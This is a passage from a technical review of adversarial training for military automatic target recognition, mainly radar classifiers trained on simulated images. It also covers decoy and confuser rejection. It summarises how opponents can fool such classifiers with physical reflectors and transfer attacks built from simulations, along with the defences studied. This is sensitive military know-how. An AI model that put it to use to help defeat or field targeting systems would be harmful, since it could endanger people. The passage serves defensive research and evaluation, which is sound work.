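The one-step attack tests the network at a single point near each image. The network can learn to be right at that point and wrong elsewhere within the budget, where an attack with several steps can find the errors. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens this to a backdoor, in which the network treats the attack's pattern as a trigger for the correct label. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* found that a collapsed network had almost completely lost the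 features that several classes share. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) proposed another explanation, and the cause is still under debate. An engineer who watches only the training loss may not notice the problem.

A weak test can miss the problem too. One method in Pan and Yao's comparison, ELLE, averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 across three runs. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce roughly those figures. Under ten-step PGD, a weaker attack, the same runs averaged 50.7% with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the failed network must have scored close to the other two.

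This casts further doubt on the 95.38% that Xu and colleagues reported on MSTAR, because they used one-step adversarial training and their transfer attacks might not have detected a collapse in robustness. Ten-step training takes so little compute for a network that small that there is hardly a reason to risk one-step training. Engineers who need one-step training for a large detector should combine it with early stopping based on robustness to a strong multi-step attack.

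To save computing, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained models first on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. Halving the width and height of the images in the first stage cut computing by 75% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Shrinking would probably reduce accuracy more in overhead imagery, where a vehicle ten pixels long would become five pixels long.

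### How much robustness more computing buys

Debenedetti and colleagues concluded in 2023 that extra computing improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues then measured the relationship on CIFAR-10 by training networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They fitted the loss with

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

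where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but $E$ remains however much anyone spends. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the generated images are.

The formula helped the researchers find better settings. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same amount of computing, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, almost a percentage point higher. Their largest network reached 73.7% after training on 500 million images, which took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. But the formula predicts a ceiling near 90%, and reaching it would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

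Part of that ceiling comes from the test. Three members of the team examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and the study judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. A budget of 8/255 is enough to do that to CIFAR-10's tiny pictures. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.5%. The same correction would be hard to make for radar images, because people cannot tell the vehicles apart even before an attack.

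The record has barely moved since, and in April 2026 the 73.7% network still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. The same network with an added filtering step scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% when the attack accounted for the filter. The top CIFAR-100 score was 42.7%. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (2026) reports 73.1% on CIFAR-10 from a much smaller model after 2,400 passes through the training images. However, its filters add random noise, and an attack that averages over this noise reduced their advantage from 6–9 points to 2–6.

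Increasing scale has helped more on larger photographs. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a network of a billion parameters on about a billion captioned web images and reached 71.0% on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. An army does not have a billion radar images of its opponent's vehicles, so this approach is practical mainly for visible-light models, which could start from a network that someone else has trained.

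A small network is less of a handicap than these records suggest. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested a range of defended ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 photographs. Two versions of one 88-million-parameter design, trained differently, scored 38.8% and 53.1%, while a 29-million-parameter network scored 50.1%. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that halving a network from its most efficient size requires only about 10% more training computation. This trade-off suits a drone, because the network is trained once but its size affects the computation needed for every image. Where a task needs a larger robust network, compression can remove much of the extra size. The radar study *ARMOR* shrank one network 18-fold.

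Ordinary training at scale also gives some protection against cruder changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on pasted objects, geometric masks, noise and changes of style. Attack success rates were 3.2 points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with a model ten times larger. Larger models also tended to have more data, so the two effects are hard to separate. When the researchers trained smaller networks on the masks, the protection extended to masks of other shapes but not of other colours, which is discouraging for anyone training models against camouflage.

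Another option is to let a model compute for longer before answering. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can make models that handle both images and text harder to fool. A model with only light adversarial training gained little from it until the researchers reduced the attack budget. A missile seeker cannot wait the extra seconds, but an analyst at a workstation might be able to.

### The loss on clean images

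Papers on robust models seldom report how an ordinary model performs on the same images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or similar design by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. These figures are for models designed to resist small changes to every pixel.

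Bunzel also compares the adversarially trained models with the best ordinary model of any design and finds much wider gaps, of 12 to 29 points. Those gaps also reflect differences in size, design and training data, so the matched figures are the better guide. However, about half of the matched figures use results from a related network because nobody had published results for the exact one.

### How often must an opponent attack?

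An army can treat the loss as the price of insurance. Suppose that adversarial training loses $L$ points on clean inputs and gains $G$ points on attacked ones, and that a share $q$ of all inputs is attacked. Average accuracy changes by $qG - (1-q)L$, which is positive only if

$$q > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

With $L = 5$ and $G = 70$, the training produces a net gain in accuracy once the opponent attacks more than about 7% of inputs. If the gain in the field is only 10 points, the break-even share rises to 33%.

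Earlier experiments show how much the results depend on the attack. The radar figures come from Peng and colleagues, the ImageNet figures from Kaufmann and colleagues, and the detector figures from Li, Chen and Hu. The last row is only a rough guide because it uses average precision, which is not a share of correct answers.

| Model and training | Attack in the test | $L$ | $G$ | Break-even share |
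|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar classifier, trained on PGD | PGD | 1.6 | 44.6 | 3.5% |
| Radar classifier, trained on PGD | Three reflectors | 1.6 | 2.8 | 36% |
| Radar classifier, trained on PGD | One reflector | 1.6 | −0.3 | Never |
| Radar classifier, trained on reflectors | One reflector | 0.7 | 41.2 | 1.7% |
| ImageNet classifier, trained on per-pixel changes | Per-pixel changes | 21.6 | 38.9 | 36% |
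| ImageNet classifier, trained on per-pixel changes | Eight unfamiliar attacks | 21.6 | 8.4 | 72% |
| Faster R-CNN with a robust backbone | Per-pixel changes | 10.7 | 32.1 | 25% |

The radar classifier loses little clean accuracy in every case, and whether the training is worthwhile depends on which attack is used in training. The ImageNet classifier loses so much clean accuracy that protection against unfamiliar attacks would outweigh the loss only if the opponent attacked most of the time.

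The break-even share also depends on which undefended model is the baseline. The top model in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking has 93.7% clean accuracy. The undefended network in the same ranking has 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, and the break-even share between the two is 1.5%. The best ordinary model that Bunzel lists has 99.5% clean accuracy. If an army could have fielded that model instead, and it also failed completely under attack, the break-even share would be 7%.

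Using more computing hardware can recover some clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It has to run both networks on every image, which is easier in a data centre than on a small drone.

The formula counts all errors equally. If an error on an attacked input does $c$ times as much harm as one on a clean input, the break-even share becomes $L/(L+cG)$. With $L = 5$, $G = 10$ and $c = 5$, it falls from 33% to 9%. This weighting might suit an air-defence unit for which one missed launcher is a disaster. But if the extra errors on clean images are civilian lorries labelled as tanks, and each is ten times as bad as a missed target, the share rises from 7% to 42% even with $G = 70$. An army therefore needs to know which errors account for the lost accuracy, and it can't learn this from average accuracy.

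The share of inputs that the opponent attacks, $q$, is hard to measure, because a vehicle that camouflage has hidden from the model leaves no record of an attack. It also changes with the defence. For example, suppose an ordinary model gets 95% of clean inputs and 5% of attacked ones right, and a robust model gets 90% and 75%. If the opponent attacks 20% of inputs when facing the ordinary model but only 2% when facing the robust one, because most attacks on it fail, average accuracy is 77% with the ordinary model and 90% with the robust one. An analyst who measured $q$ after the robust model was deployed would find 2%, which is below the 7% at which the two models are equally accurate, and might wrongly conclude that the adversarial training had not been worthwhile.

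But the opponent may also switch to an attack the training did not cover. If the opponent still attacks 20% of the time and the robust model gets only 15% of those inputs right, its average accuracy is 75%, two points below the ordinary model's.

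## Training on simulated radar images and testing on real ones

Adversarial training can raise accuracy even when nobody is trying to fool the model. Classifiers trained only on simulated radar images do much worse on real ones, and in experiments on MSTAR, adversarial training raised accuracy on real images by 11 to 16 percentage points. This gain makes the loss $L$ in the break-even formula negative, so the training is worthwhile even if the opponent never attacks. Most of the evidence comes from one French group that tested on one set of real images.

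### Why simulated images differ from measured ones

*Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), a study of training on simulated images alone, describes collecting radar images of particular foreign tanks or aircraft as nearly impossible. Simulating them requires only a 3D model of the vehicle, a description of its materials and the radar's settings. Software then computes the echoes from any angle, and every image is correctly labeled.

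Computed images never exactly match real ones. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, written by the dataset's makers, lists the main causes. Engineers usually simulate flat, evenly rough, empty ground, while real ground has slopes, rocks, plants and several kinds of soil. Real vehicles have dents and dirt that the simulated ones lack. The software also approximates how radar waves scatter, because an exact calculation would take too long.

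Researchers building the SAMPLE dataset tried to remove every difference they could control between the simulated and measured images. They started from 3D models of the vehicles in the MSTAR measurements and used photographs and notes from that campaign to set doors, hatches and equipment as they were when measured. Because the radar's wavelength was about 3 centimetres, they checked parts of that size. The public set has 1,345 pairs of measured and simulated images of ten vehicles, all viewed from within the same 70° range of compass directions.

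A network can do very well on simulated images by using details that exist only in the simulation, and adversarial training may discourage this. Suppose the 10,000 weak features in the example by Tsipras and colleagues match the label only because of the simulation software's approximations. A model with ordinary training relies on those features, so it would be right 99.9% of the time on simulated images but 50% of the time on measured ones. A robust model would be right 95% of the time on both. This is a plausible explanation for the results that follow, but none of the experiments tested it directly.

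### From 91% to 20%

*Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) trained networks on SAMPLE's simulated images and tested them on the measured ones. Ordinary training gave 64% accuracy. Adversarial training raised this to 77%, but a combination of three simpler methods raised it to 91%. The three were adding random noise to the images, dropout, and label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of its answers. Averaging the predictions of several networks brought the best combinations to almost 95%.

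In 2022, Camus and colleagues objected that no army would have simulations this close to the vehicles it meets. SAMPLE's makers had also shifted each measured image so that the vehicle lined up with the one in the matching simulated image. This requires knowing which vehicle is in the image, which is what the classifier is supposed to determine.

The team then built a less convenient test. They downloaded one off-the-shelf 3D model for each of the ten MSTAR classes and simulated the radar images with MOCEM, a program Scalian DS develops for the French defence ministry. The 3D models had predictable errors. The bulldozer's blade was raised, while the real one was on the ground. The truck was 40 centimetres too long and had no winch, and some turrets pointed the wrong way. The team did copy the radar's characteristics, since an army knows its own sensor. They simulated each vehicle at every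 half degree of rotation and at three radar heights, which took two weeks on two ordinary computers.

Camus and colleagues tested on MSTAR's standard test set, which includes versions of the T-72 tank and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle that the simulation did not cover. For every setting, they averaged the results of 50 separate trainings of a ResNet18, so chance variation between runs should hardly affect the comparison. The table gives percentage accuracy on measured images.

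| Training | SAMPLE | Downloaded models | Downloaded models, random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 23.5 | 43.1 |
| Adversarial | 76.8 | 27.2 | 54.5 |
| Noise and dropout | 88.3 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Noise, dropout and label smoothing | 91.1 | 20.3 | 31.4 |
| Noise, dropout and adversarial | 89.5 | 21.9 | 36.9 |

The accuracy of the training recipe that had performed best on SAMPLE fell from 91% to 20%, twice what guessing would give. Training went smoothly in every case, so an engineer without measured images would have had no warning of poor accuracy.

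Part of the drop in accuracy came from the vehicle's position in the image. When the team randomly shifted each simulated image by up to five pixels during training, accuracy rose to 43% with ordinary training and 54% with adversarial training. Adversarial training was the only method that, used alone, raised accuracy by more than about a point. Noise and dropout together, which had added 24 points on SAMPLE, lowered accuracy by 13 points here, so a recipe tuned on SAMPLE would have done harm.

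To check whether MOCEM's images were worse than SAMPLE's, the team went back to SAMPLE's own simulations and made only the test harder, by undoing the shifts and adding measured images of other T-72s and BMP-2s. The best accuracy fell from 91% to 49%. Random shifts raised it to 66% for a network trained with noise, dropout and adversarial training, compared with 56% for noise and dropout alone. So the close match explained much of the original success, and without it adversarial training again added about ten points. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) has since added the rest of the public MSTAR images to SAMPLE, so other researchers can also test on vehicle variants.

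### Randomising the simulation

Camus and colleagues then combined adversarial training with domain randomisation, a technique roboticists developed for training robots in simulation. Engineers vary the simulated conditions so widely that the real ones probably fall within the range, instead of simulating only their best guess.

On each pass through the training images, the program drew new random values for each image's resolution, sensor noise, vehicle position, and background brightness and texture. The background's average power could vary by a factor of about 30. The program also deleted a random half of the vehicle's brightest points. It worked from stored echoes and shadows, so it did not need to run the simulator again. One consumer graphics card produced more than 300,000 altered images a minute.

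The full method reached 75% accuracy on MSTAR. The team also removed its parts one after another to measure how much each contributed. The table shows accuracy rising from top to bottom as the parts are added.

| Step added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ResNet18, ordinary training) | 23.5 |
| Random shifts | 43.1 |
| Randomised simulation settings | 50.5 |
| Adversarial training | 66.7 |
| DenseNet121 in place of ResNet18 | 73.4 |
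| Average of ten networks | 74.2 |
| Average over 20 shifted copies of each test image | 75.3 |

Adversarial training added 16 points, more than any other step except the shifts. It had added only 11 points without randomised settings, though the two figures come from different versions of adversarial training. The gain from each step also depends on the order in which the steps are added, and the team tried only one order. They never trained a DenseNet121 without adversarial training, for instance, so adversarial training might add less than 16 points to a better network.

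The seven-point gain from randomising the settings is probably an underestimate. It applies only if the engineer would otherwise have picked a background brightness close to MSTAR's true average, which they couldn't have known without measured images. With the worst brightness level tested, accuracy was only 25.5% before randomising, and randomising added 25 points.

The gain from DenseNet121 may come from its depth or design, since it has many more layers than ResNet18. Camus and colleagues attribute the gain to the harder training needing a bigger network, but DenseNet121 has fewer parameters than ResNet18, about 7 million compared with about 11 million.

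The reported improvement over earlier methods is 48 points, from 27% to 75%. Adversarial training with only random shifts added reached 54%, so a fairer figure is 21 points. The 75% is an average, and accuracy varied widely between vehicles. The method recognised 96% of the images of the self-propelled howitzer and 48% of those of the BRDM-2, a scout car.

In a smaller test on five vehicles within SAMPLE's range of angles, increasing the number of simulated training images from 386 to 2,215 also raised accuracy, from 64% to 79%.

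### Why they preferred a single-step attack

Inkawhich and colleagues had used PGD with 50 steps and limited the change to each pixel. Camus and colleagues used the one-step fast gradient sign method and limited the overall size of the change instead. Using one step cut the computing from about 34 times that of ordinary training to 1.7 times.

They report that each switch also made the models more accurate on measured images, and cite earlier work in which one-step training did better than PGD. They give no figures for either comparison and don't say which images they used to choose between the methods. If they used the MSTAR test set, the 75% is a little too high.

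Limiting the overall size of the change may suit radar better than limiting the change to each pixel. The overall limit was 2. On an image of 128 by 128 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, that allows a change of about 0.016 to every pixel, or a change from black to white in four pixels. A missing fuel drum or a turned turret looks more like a large change to a few pixels. This is only a guess at why the method worked, since nobody has tested it.

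One-step adversarial training can end in a sudden loss of robustness. This matters less when the goal is accuracy on untampered images, because errors in a 3D model aren't chosen to exploit a network's weak points. Camus and colleagues did not test their finished models against attacks, however, so their results give an army no grounds for calling a classifier trained this way hardened against an opponent.

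### Another tank of the same type

An accuracy of 75% is well below the 95% or more that networks reach after training on measured MSTAR images, but those networks are tested on the same individual vehicles they were trained on. Camus and colleagues trained a network on measured images that included only one version of the T-72 and one of the BMP-2. It recognised 93% of test images of the same T-72 but 72% of images of the other two versions. For the BMP-2, the figures were 80% and 68%.

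The method trained only on simulated images scored 77% on the T-72 and 80% on the BMP-2. The comparison with the network trained on measured images isn't quite even, because that network had neither adversarial training nor randomised settings. The comparison also covers only two of the ten vehicle types. Still, training on real images of one tank may prepare a network for another tank no better than training on many varied simulated images.

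### Better simulators

Later gains came largely from the simulation. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares MOCEM with Salsa, a newer program from the same company. MOCEM searches the 3D model for plates, corners and other standard reflecting shapes and computes their echoes from formulas. Salsa traces rays as they bounce around the vehicle, up to five times in this study. The team used the same kind of downloaded 3D models for both programs and trained with ADASCA, their new name for their combination of adversarial training and randomised settings.

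Accuracy on MSTAR was 80.6% after training on MOCEM's images, 86.4% with Salsa's and 87.9% with both. The MOCEM result was 75% in 2022, and the team attributes the improvement to computing the images on a finer grid before reducing them to the radar's resolution. Many of the remaining errors involved two similar tanks, with 20% of T-72 images labelled as T-62s. Counting both as "main battle tank" raises accuracy to 92%.

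Researchers who work on one test set for several years can unintentionally fit their methods to it. The 2025 study is somewhat reassuring on this point because the team says it got similar results on another set of measured images. These showed different vehicles, came from a different radar, and had never been seen by the people who made the simulations and trained the models. The team published no figures from that trial.

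By July 2026, simulating a set of training images took less time than training a network on them. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, produced 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card, while training each network took a few hours. The resulting models reached 86% on MSTAR. Using rays a hundred times denser increased the simulation time to seven hours and brought no gain.

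They used this speed to study how the ground in the training images affects recognition. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the soil around it, so the same tank looks different on tarmac and on a ploughed field. Models trained on images without these bounces scored 78%, and models trained on images with perfectly flat ground scored 79%. Models trained with a single kind of rough ground scored between 82% and 86%, depending on which of nine kinds was used.

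The team then made 648,000 images in under four hours, with 30 versions of the ground for each view. Drawing a rough surface at random for each training image gave 86.5% for a single network and 87% for an average of five. This is no real improvement on the best single surface, which gave 86.4%, but the engineer doesn't have to know which surface is best.

MSTAR can't be used to show much more than this because, as far as the team knows, its vehicles all stood on the same field. Models trained on varied surfaces averaged 94% on simulated test images with various surfaces. Models trained on one surface scored about four points lower when tested on a different one.

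### How much of this is due to adversarial training

Neither of the later studies trained a model without adversarial training, so the rise from 75% to 87% does not show how much the technique still contributes. Its contribution may well have shrunk, because if it works by compensating for the simulator's errors, it should help less as simulators improve. On SAMPLE, where the simulation matched the vehicles closely, adding adversarial training to noise and dropout raised accuracy by about one point, from 88.3% to 89.5%. On the harder version of that test, it raised accuracy by ten points.

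The 87% is also clean accuracy, since no crew had hung nets or bolted reflectors on the MSTAR vehicles. Adversarial training had to compensate only for accidental errors, such as a turret pointing the wrong way in a downloaded model, whereas an opponent picks the changes that do the most damage. Radar networks trained on PGD examples had been no better than undefended ones against a single well-placed reflector, and nothing in the simulation studies suggests that these models would do better. Simulators could add nets, reflectors and even decoys to the training images, but only the kinds that someone has thought of in advance.

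### Attacks built from simulated images

An opponent can use simulation too. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker that has no access to the defender's model or measured images. The attacker does have its own tanks, and can work out much about the radar from intelligence and intercepted signals. It can therefore simulate images and use them to train a substitute model for a transfer attack.

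Peng and colleagues tested attacks on the SAMPLE dataset against eleven undefended networks trained on measured images, using a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. PGD attacks built on a substitute network trained on measured images succeeded 52% of the time on average. When the substitute was trained only on simulated images, the success rate fell to 25%. It rose to 47% after they adjusted that substitute without using any measured images. Random noise of the same strength fooled the networks less than 0.2% of the time.

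Several features of the test favour the attacker. Each measured image had a simulated counterpart from the same angle, and the attacker computed the attack on the simulated image and applied it pixel for pixel to the measured one. The attack succeeded less often when the substitute and the defender's networks trained on different random portions of the data. The networks had also trained on the images under attack, which makes it harder to tell how they would perform on new ones.

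However, SAMPLE's close match between 3D model and vehicle is a more reasonable assumption here than it was for recognition. The enemy owns the tank and can measure it in detail, while a defender has to use whatever 3D model of the tank it can find.

Peng and colleagues also tried reflectors, which an opponent could use without access to the defender's system. They computed three reflectors on simulated images and added them to 100 measured images. The altered images fooled four networks 26% of the time on average, and 35% with the adjusted substitute. The reflectors existed only in software, but the result suggests that an opponent could plan where to put real reflectors without seeing an image from the defender's radar.

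A substitute model could produce good attacks without classifying measured images well. Adding noise during training raised the substitute's accuracy on measured images from 66% to 91% but lowered the success rate of its attacks from 25% to 18%. The adjusted substitute produced the most successful attacks, although it recognised only 47% of measured images. An opponent whose simulations are too crude for target recognition may therefore still be able to build attacks from them.

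Keeping measured images secret weakens such attacks but does not prevent them. A defender can build the same attacks from its own simulations and test its classifier against them before fielding it, without any images from the opponent. All eleven networks in the 2024 test had ordinary training, so it is still unknown how far adversarial training would reduce the 47%.

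## Training with decoys, confusers and a reject class

Adversarial training produces no examples of decoys, so engineers have to add non-targets to the training data. Where researchers have measured the effect, this reduced accuracy on real targets only slightly. But published radar results imply that a model set to accept 95% of real targets would still accept between a quarter and two-thirds of unfamiliar vehicles, and more when training images are scarce. Hardly anyone has published tests with actual military decoys.

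### Why an ordinary classifier always picks a known target

A classifier computes one raw score $s_i$ for each class it knows. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The probabilities always add up to one, so the model has to divide every object among the classes it knows. Suppose it knows tanks, trucks and howitzers, and a real tank scores 3, 0 and 0, which makes the probability of "tank" 91%. A farm tractor that matches nothing well might score −5, −8 and −8, but its probability of "tank" is also 91%, because softmax uses only the differences between scores.

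Ordinary training does not correct this. Inkawhich (2021), in the Duke University doctoral thesis *Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods*, attributes the problem to the training objective, which rewards only accurate and confident answers on known classes.

The simplest remedy is to reject any object whose highest probability falls below a threshold, but the tractor would pass any threshold that the tank passes. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) also notes that engineers have to choose the threshold from known classes alone, so it may not suit unknown ones. The objects most like a target, which include good decoys, cause the most trouble. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that many rejection methods accept such objects with high confidence, and that a stronger image network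 can make this worse.

Some methods use the raw scores instead of the probabilities. One measure is the energy, $E = -\ln \sum_i e^{s_i}$, which is −3.1 for the tank and 4.9 for the tractor, so a threshold on energy would separate the two. But a tractor's raw scores will be low only by luck unless training has pushed them down.

### Three ways to train for rejection

A reject class is an extra output meaning "none of the known targets". Engineers assign it images of known confusers, such as tractors, buses and captured decoys, and train the network as usual. The network learns to distinguish those objects from targets, but it isn't trained to reject anything else.

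Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced, needs no extra output. It trains the model to be unsure about a large, varied collection of outside images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\left[L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), \mathcal{U})\right]$$

The first term is ordinary training on targets $x$ with labels $y$. In the second, $\tilde{x}$ is an outside image and $\mathcal{U}$ is an even split across the known classes, such as 10% each for ten classes. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. For the tractor above, the second loss is 2.09 when the model assigns 91% probability to "tank", and 1.10, its minimum, when it assigns a third to each of the three classes. In use, the system rejects any object whose highest probability is too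 low.

The third method alters the outside images before training on them. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, use one step against the energy:

$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x} - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x E_\theta(\tilde{x})$$

This uses the fast gradient sign method for a different goal, which is to make the model score an image from outside the known classes as more like a known object. The model must then learn to give the altered image low confidence too.

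A made-up example shows how each method moves the decision boundary. Suppose a thermal classifier uses only the temperature difference between a vehicle's engine deck and the ground. In its training data, the difference is 6 to 10 °C for trucks and 18 to 26 °C for tanks, and training puts each boundary halfway between the nearest examples on either side. The reject class contains unheated decoys, with a difference of 0 °C. Outlier exposure uses a wider collection, in which the objects closest to the vehicles on this measure are at 0 °C and 36 °C. The third method moves those two objects 4 °C closer, to 4 °C and 32 °C.

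| Training | "Truck" (°C) | "Tank" (°C) | Rejected (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | below 14 | above 14 | nothing |
| Reject class | 3 to 14 | above 14 | below 3 |
| Outlier exposure | 3 to 14 | 14 to 31 | below 3 or above 31 |
| Outlier exposure, altered images | 5 to 14 | 14 to 29 | below 5 or above 29 |

After ordinary training, the model labels an unheated inflatable tank "truck". All three other methods reject it. A decoy with a crude heater at 40 °C gets past the reject class, because no training example showed where the range ends on the hot side. A decoy at 30 °C gets past outlier exposure but not the third method, and one at 22 °C gets past every method. The tightest boundary also rejects a real tank that has reached 30 °C after a hard drive. Real networks use thousands of measurements instead of one, so a new decoy can differ from the training examples in far more ways.

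Botschen and colleagues measured how well each kind of training separates familiar from unfamiliar images on CIFAR-100. They report the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen known object as more familiar than a randomly chosen outside one. Guessing gives 50%. When energy was used as the score, the AUROC was 81.8% after ordinary training, 84.4% with outlier exposure and 93.7% with altered outside images. Accuracy on the known classes fell from 75.5% to 74.8%.

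However, adding random noise to the outside images already gave 91.1%, so the adversarial step accounts for only a small part of the gain. Botschen and colleagues report that training with the stronger PGD attack worked less well than training with a one-step attack. They tested robustness only with a one-step attack, which is a weak test.

### Radar tests with vehicles left out of training

Radar engineers studied confusers long before they used deep networks. *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data* (Ramamoorthy and Casasent, 2004) tested a classifier for eight MSTAR targets against two confusers. *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data* (Patnaik and Casasent, 2007) used all ten targets and kept every confuser out of training and tuning, which is the fairer test.

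Zelnio, Ross and Bryant (2005), in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, found that examples of some confusers helped a system distinguish targets from other confusers. Their system compared each MSTAR image with stored models of the targets and declared a target if the match was close enough. They then added models of some confusers, along with estimates of how likely each match score was for targets and for confusers, and tested the system on confusers it had no models of. At a setting that accepted 10% of those confusers, the share of real targets detected rose from 40% to 65%. At a setting that detected 90% of targets, the share of confusers accepted fell from 50% but was still 35%.

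The problem recurred in a different form with deep networks. In *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) combined outlier exposure with adversarial changes to the outlier images. In tests on SAMPLE with some vehicle classes held out, the method nearly doubled the detection of unknown objects in key settings, and it also worked well when all the training images were simulated. The work became a chapter of the Duke thesis, which concludes that a model can be accurate in unfamiliar conditions and still reject vehicles closely related to its targets.

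A later paper, *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023), reports less encouraging results for an army with few labelled images. The network first learned general features from about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, 90% of them of ships. A small classifier then learned seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicles from as few as one image each, using the same ship-heavy collection as the outside images. The other three MSTAR vehicles appeared only in the test. The table gives the AUROC in per cent with 25 images per target.

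| Outside objects in the test | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR vehicles | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| Simulated radar targets on roads | 68.3 | 97.3 |
| Simulated radar targets on grass | 52.5 | 87.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2 | 95.8 |
| Random noise | 21.3 | 99.5 |

Outlier exposure corrected gross errors, such as assigning higher confidence to random noise than to real vehicles. It improved rejection of other military vehicles by only two points, because ships look different from tanks and training on them did little to help the model tell tanks from similar vehicles. Recognition accuracy changed little. With all ten MSTAR vehicles as targets, it fell from 90.6% to 89.3% when the model had 25 images of each, and rose slightly when it had five.

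Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, trained on confusers much closer to the targets. They used SAMPLE enlarged with other MSTAR vehicles, and divided it into ten targets, three confusers for training and a remainder that the networks met only in the test. They identify the vehicles by number, so it isn't possible to tell how similar the held-out ones were to the targets. Besides rewarding uncertainty about confusers, their loss controls the length $\lVert F \rVert$ of the list of 128 numbers with which the network describes an image internally. The added penalty is

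$$\begin{cases}\max(50 - \lVert F \rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{for a target}\\ \lVert F \rVert^2 & \text{for a confuser}\end{cases}$$

Training pushes the feature vectors of targets outside a sphere of radius 50 and pulls those of confusers toward its centre. The system rejects an object if its feature vector is shorter than a threshold set between 0 and 50.

A single network trained only on simulated images had an AUROC of 82.3% for rejecting confusers. Adding 250 measured images to the training data raised it to 91.2%, and then combining 25 networks raised it to 95.2%. Without measured images, combining networks made rejection slightly worse. The difference between simulated and real radar images therefore affects how well networks reject confusers, as well as how well they recognize targets.

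AUROC does not directly give the rate that matters in use, which is the share of outside objects a model accepts at a given setting. That rate can be calculated from the AUROC if the scores of targets and outside objects follow bell curves of equal width. The two pairs of rates that Zelnio and colleagues published for their improved system fit this assumption closely. The next table applies it to the three studies, and the last column estimates the share of outside objects accepted when the model accepts 95% of real targets.

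| Model | Held-out objects | AUROC (%) | Accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored confuser models, 2005 | Confusers missing from the library | 88 (estimated) | 49 |
| Outlier exposure, 5 images per target, 2023 | Three MSTAR vehicles | 67.2 | 84 |
| Outlier exposure, 25 images per target, 2023 | Three MSTAR vehicles | 84.0 | 59 |
| One network, simulated images only, 2025 | Numbered SAMPLE and MSTAR vehicles | 82.3 | 63 |
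| One network, 250 measured images, 2025 | The same | 91.2 | 39 |
| 25 networks, 250 measured images, 2025 | The same | 95.2 | 24 |

Even in the best row, the model fails to reject about one unfamiliar vehicle in four. Flynn and colleagues found that many confusers were misclassified as one of two particular targets. When errors cluster like this, an average rejection rate may not show that a particular decoy nearly always succeeds.

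The choice of held-out vehicles can make a test easy or hard. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trained on seven MSTAR classes and held out the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72. This made the test hard, because the known classes included the BTR-60 and the T-62, close relatives of the BTR-70 and the T-72. The study found that methods that recognise known vehicles well also tend to reject unknown ones well. However, Chen and colleagues found that stronger networks sometimes accepted close lookalikes more readily, which is a reason not to rely on this pattern for them.

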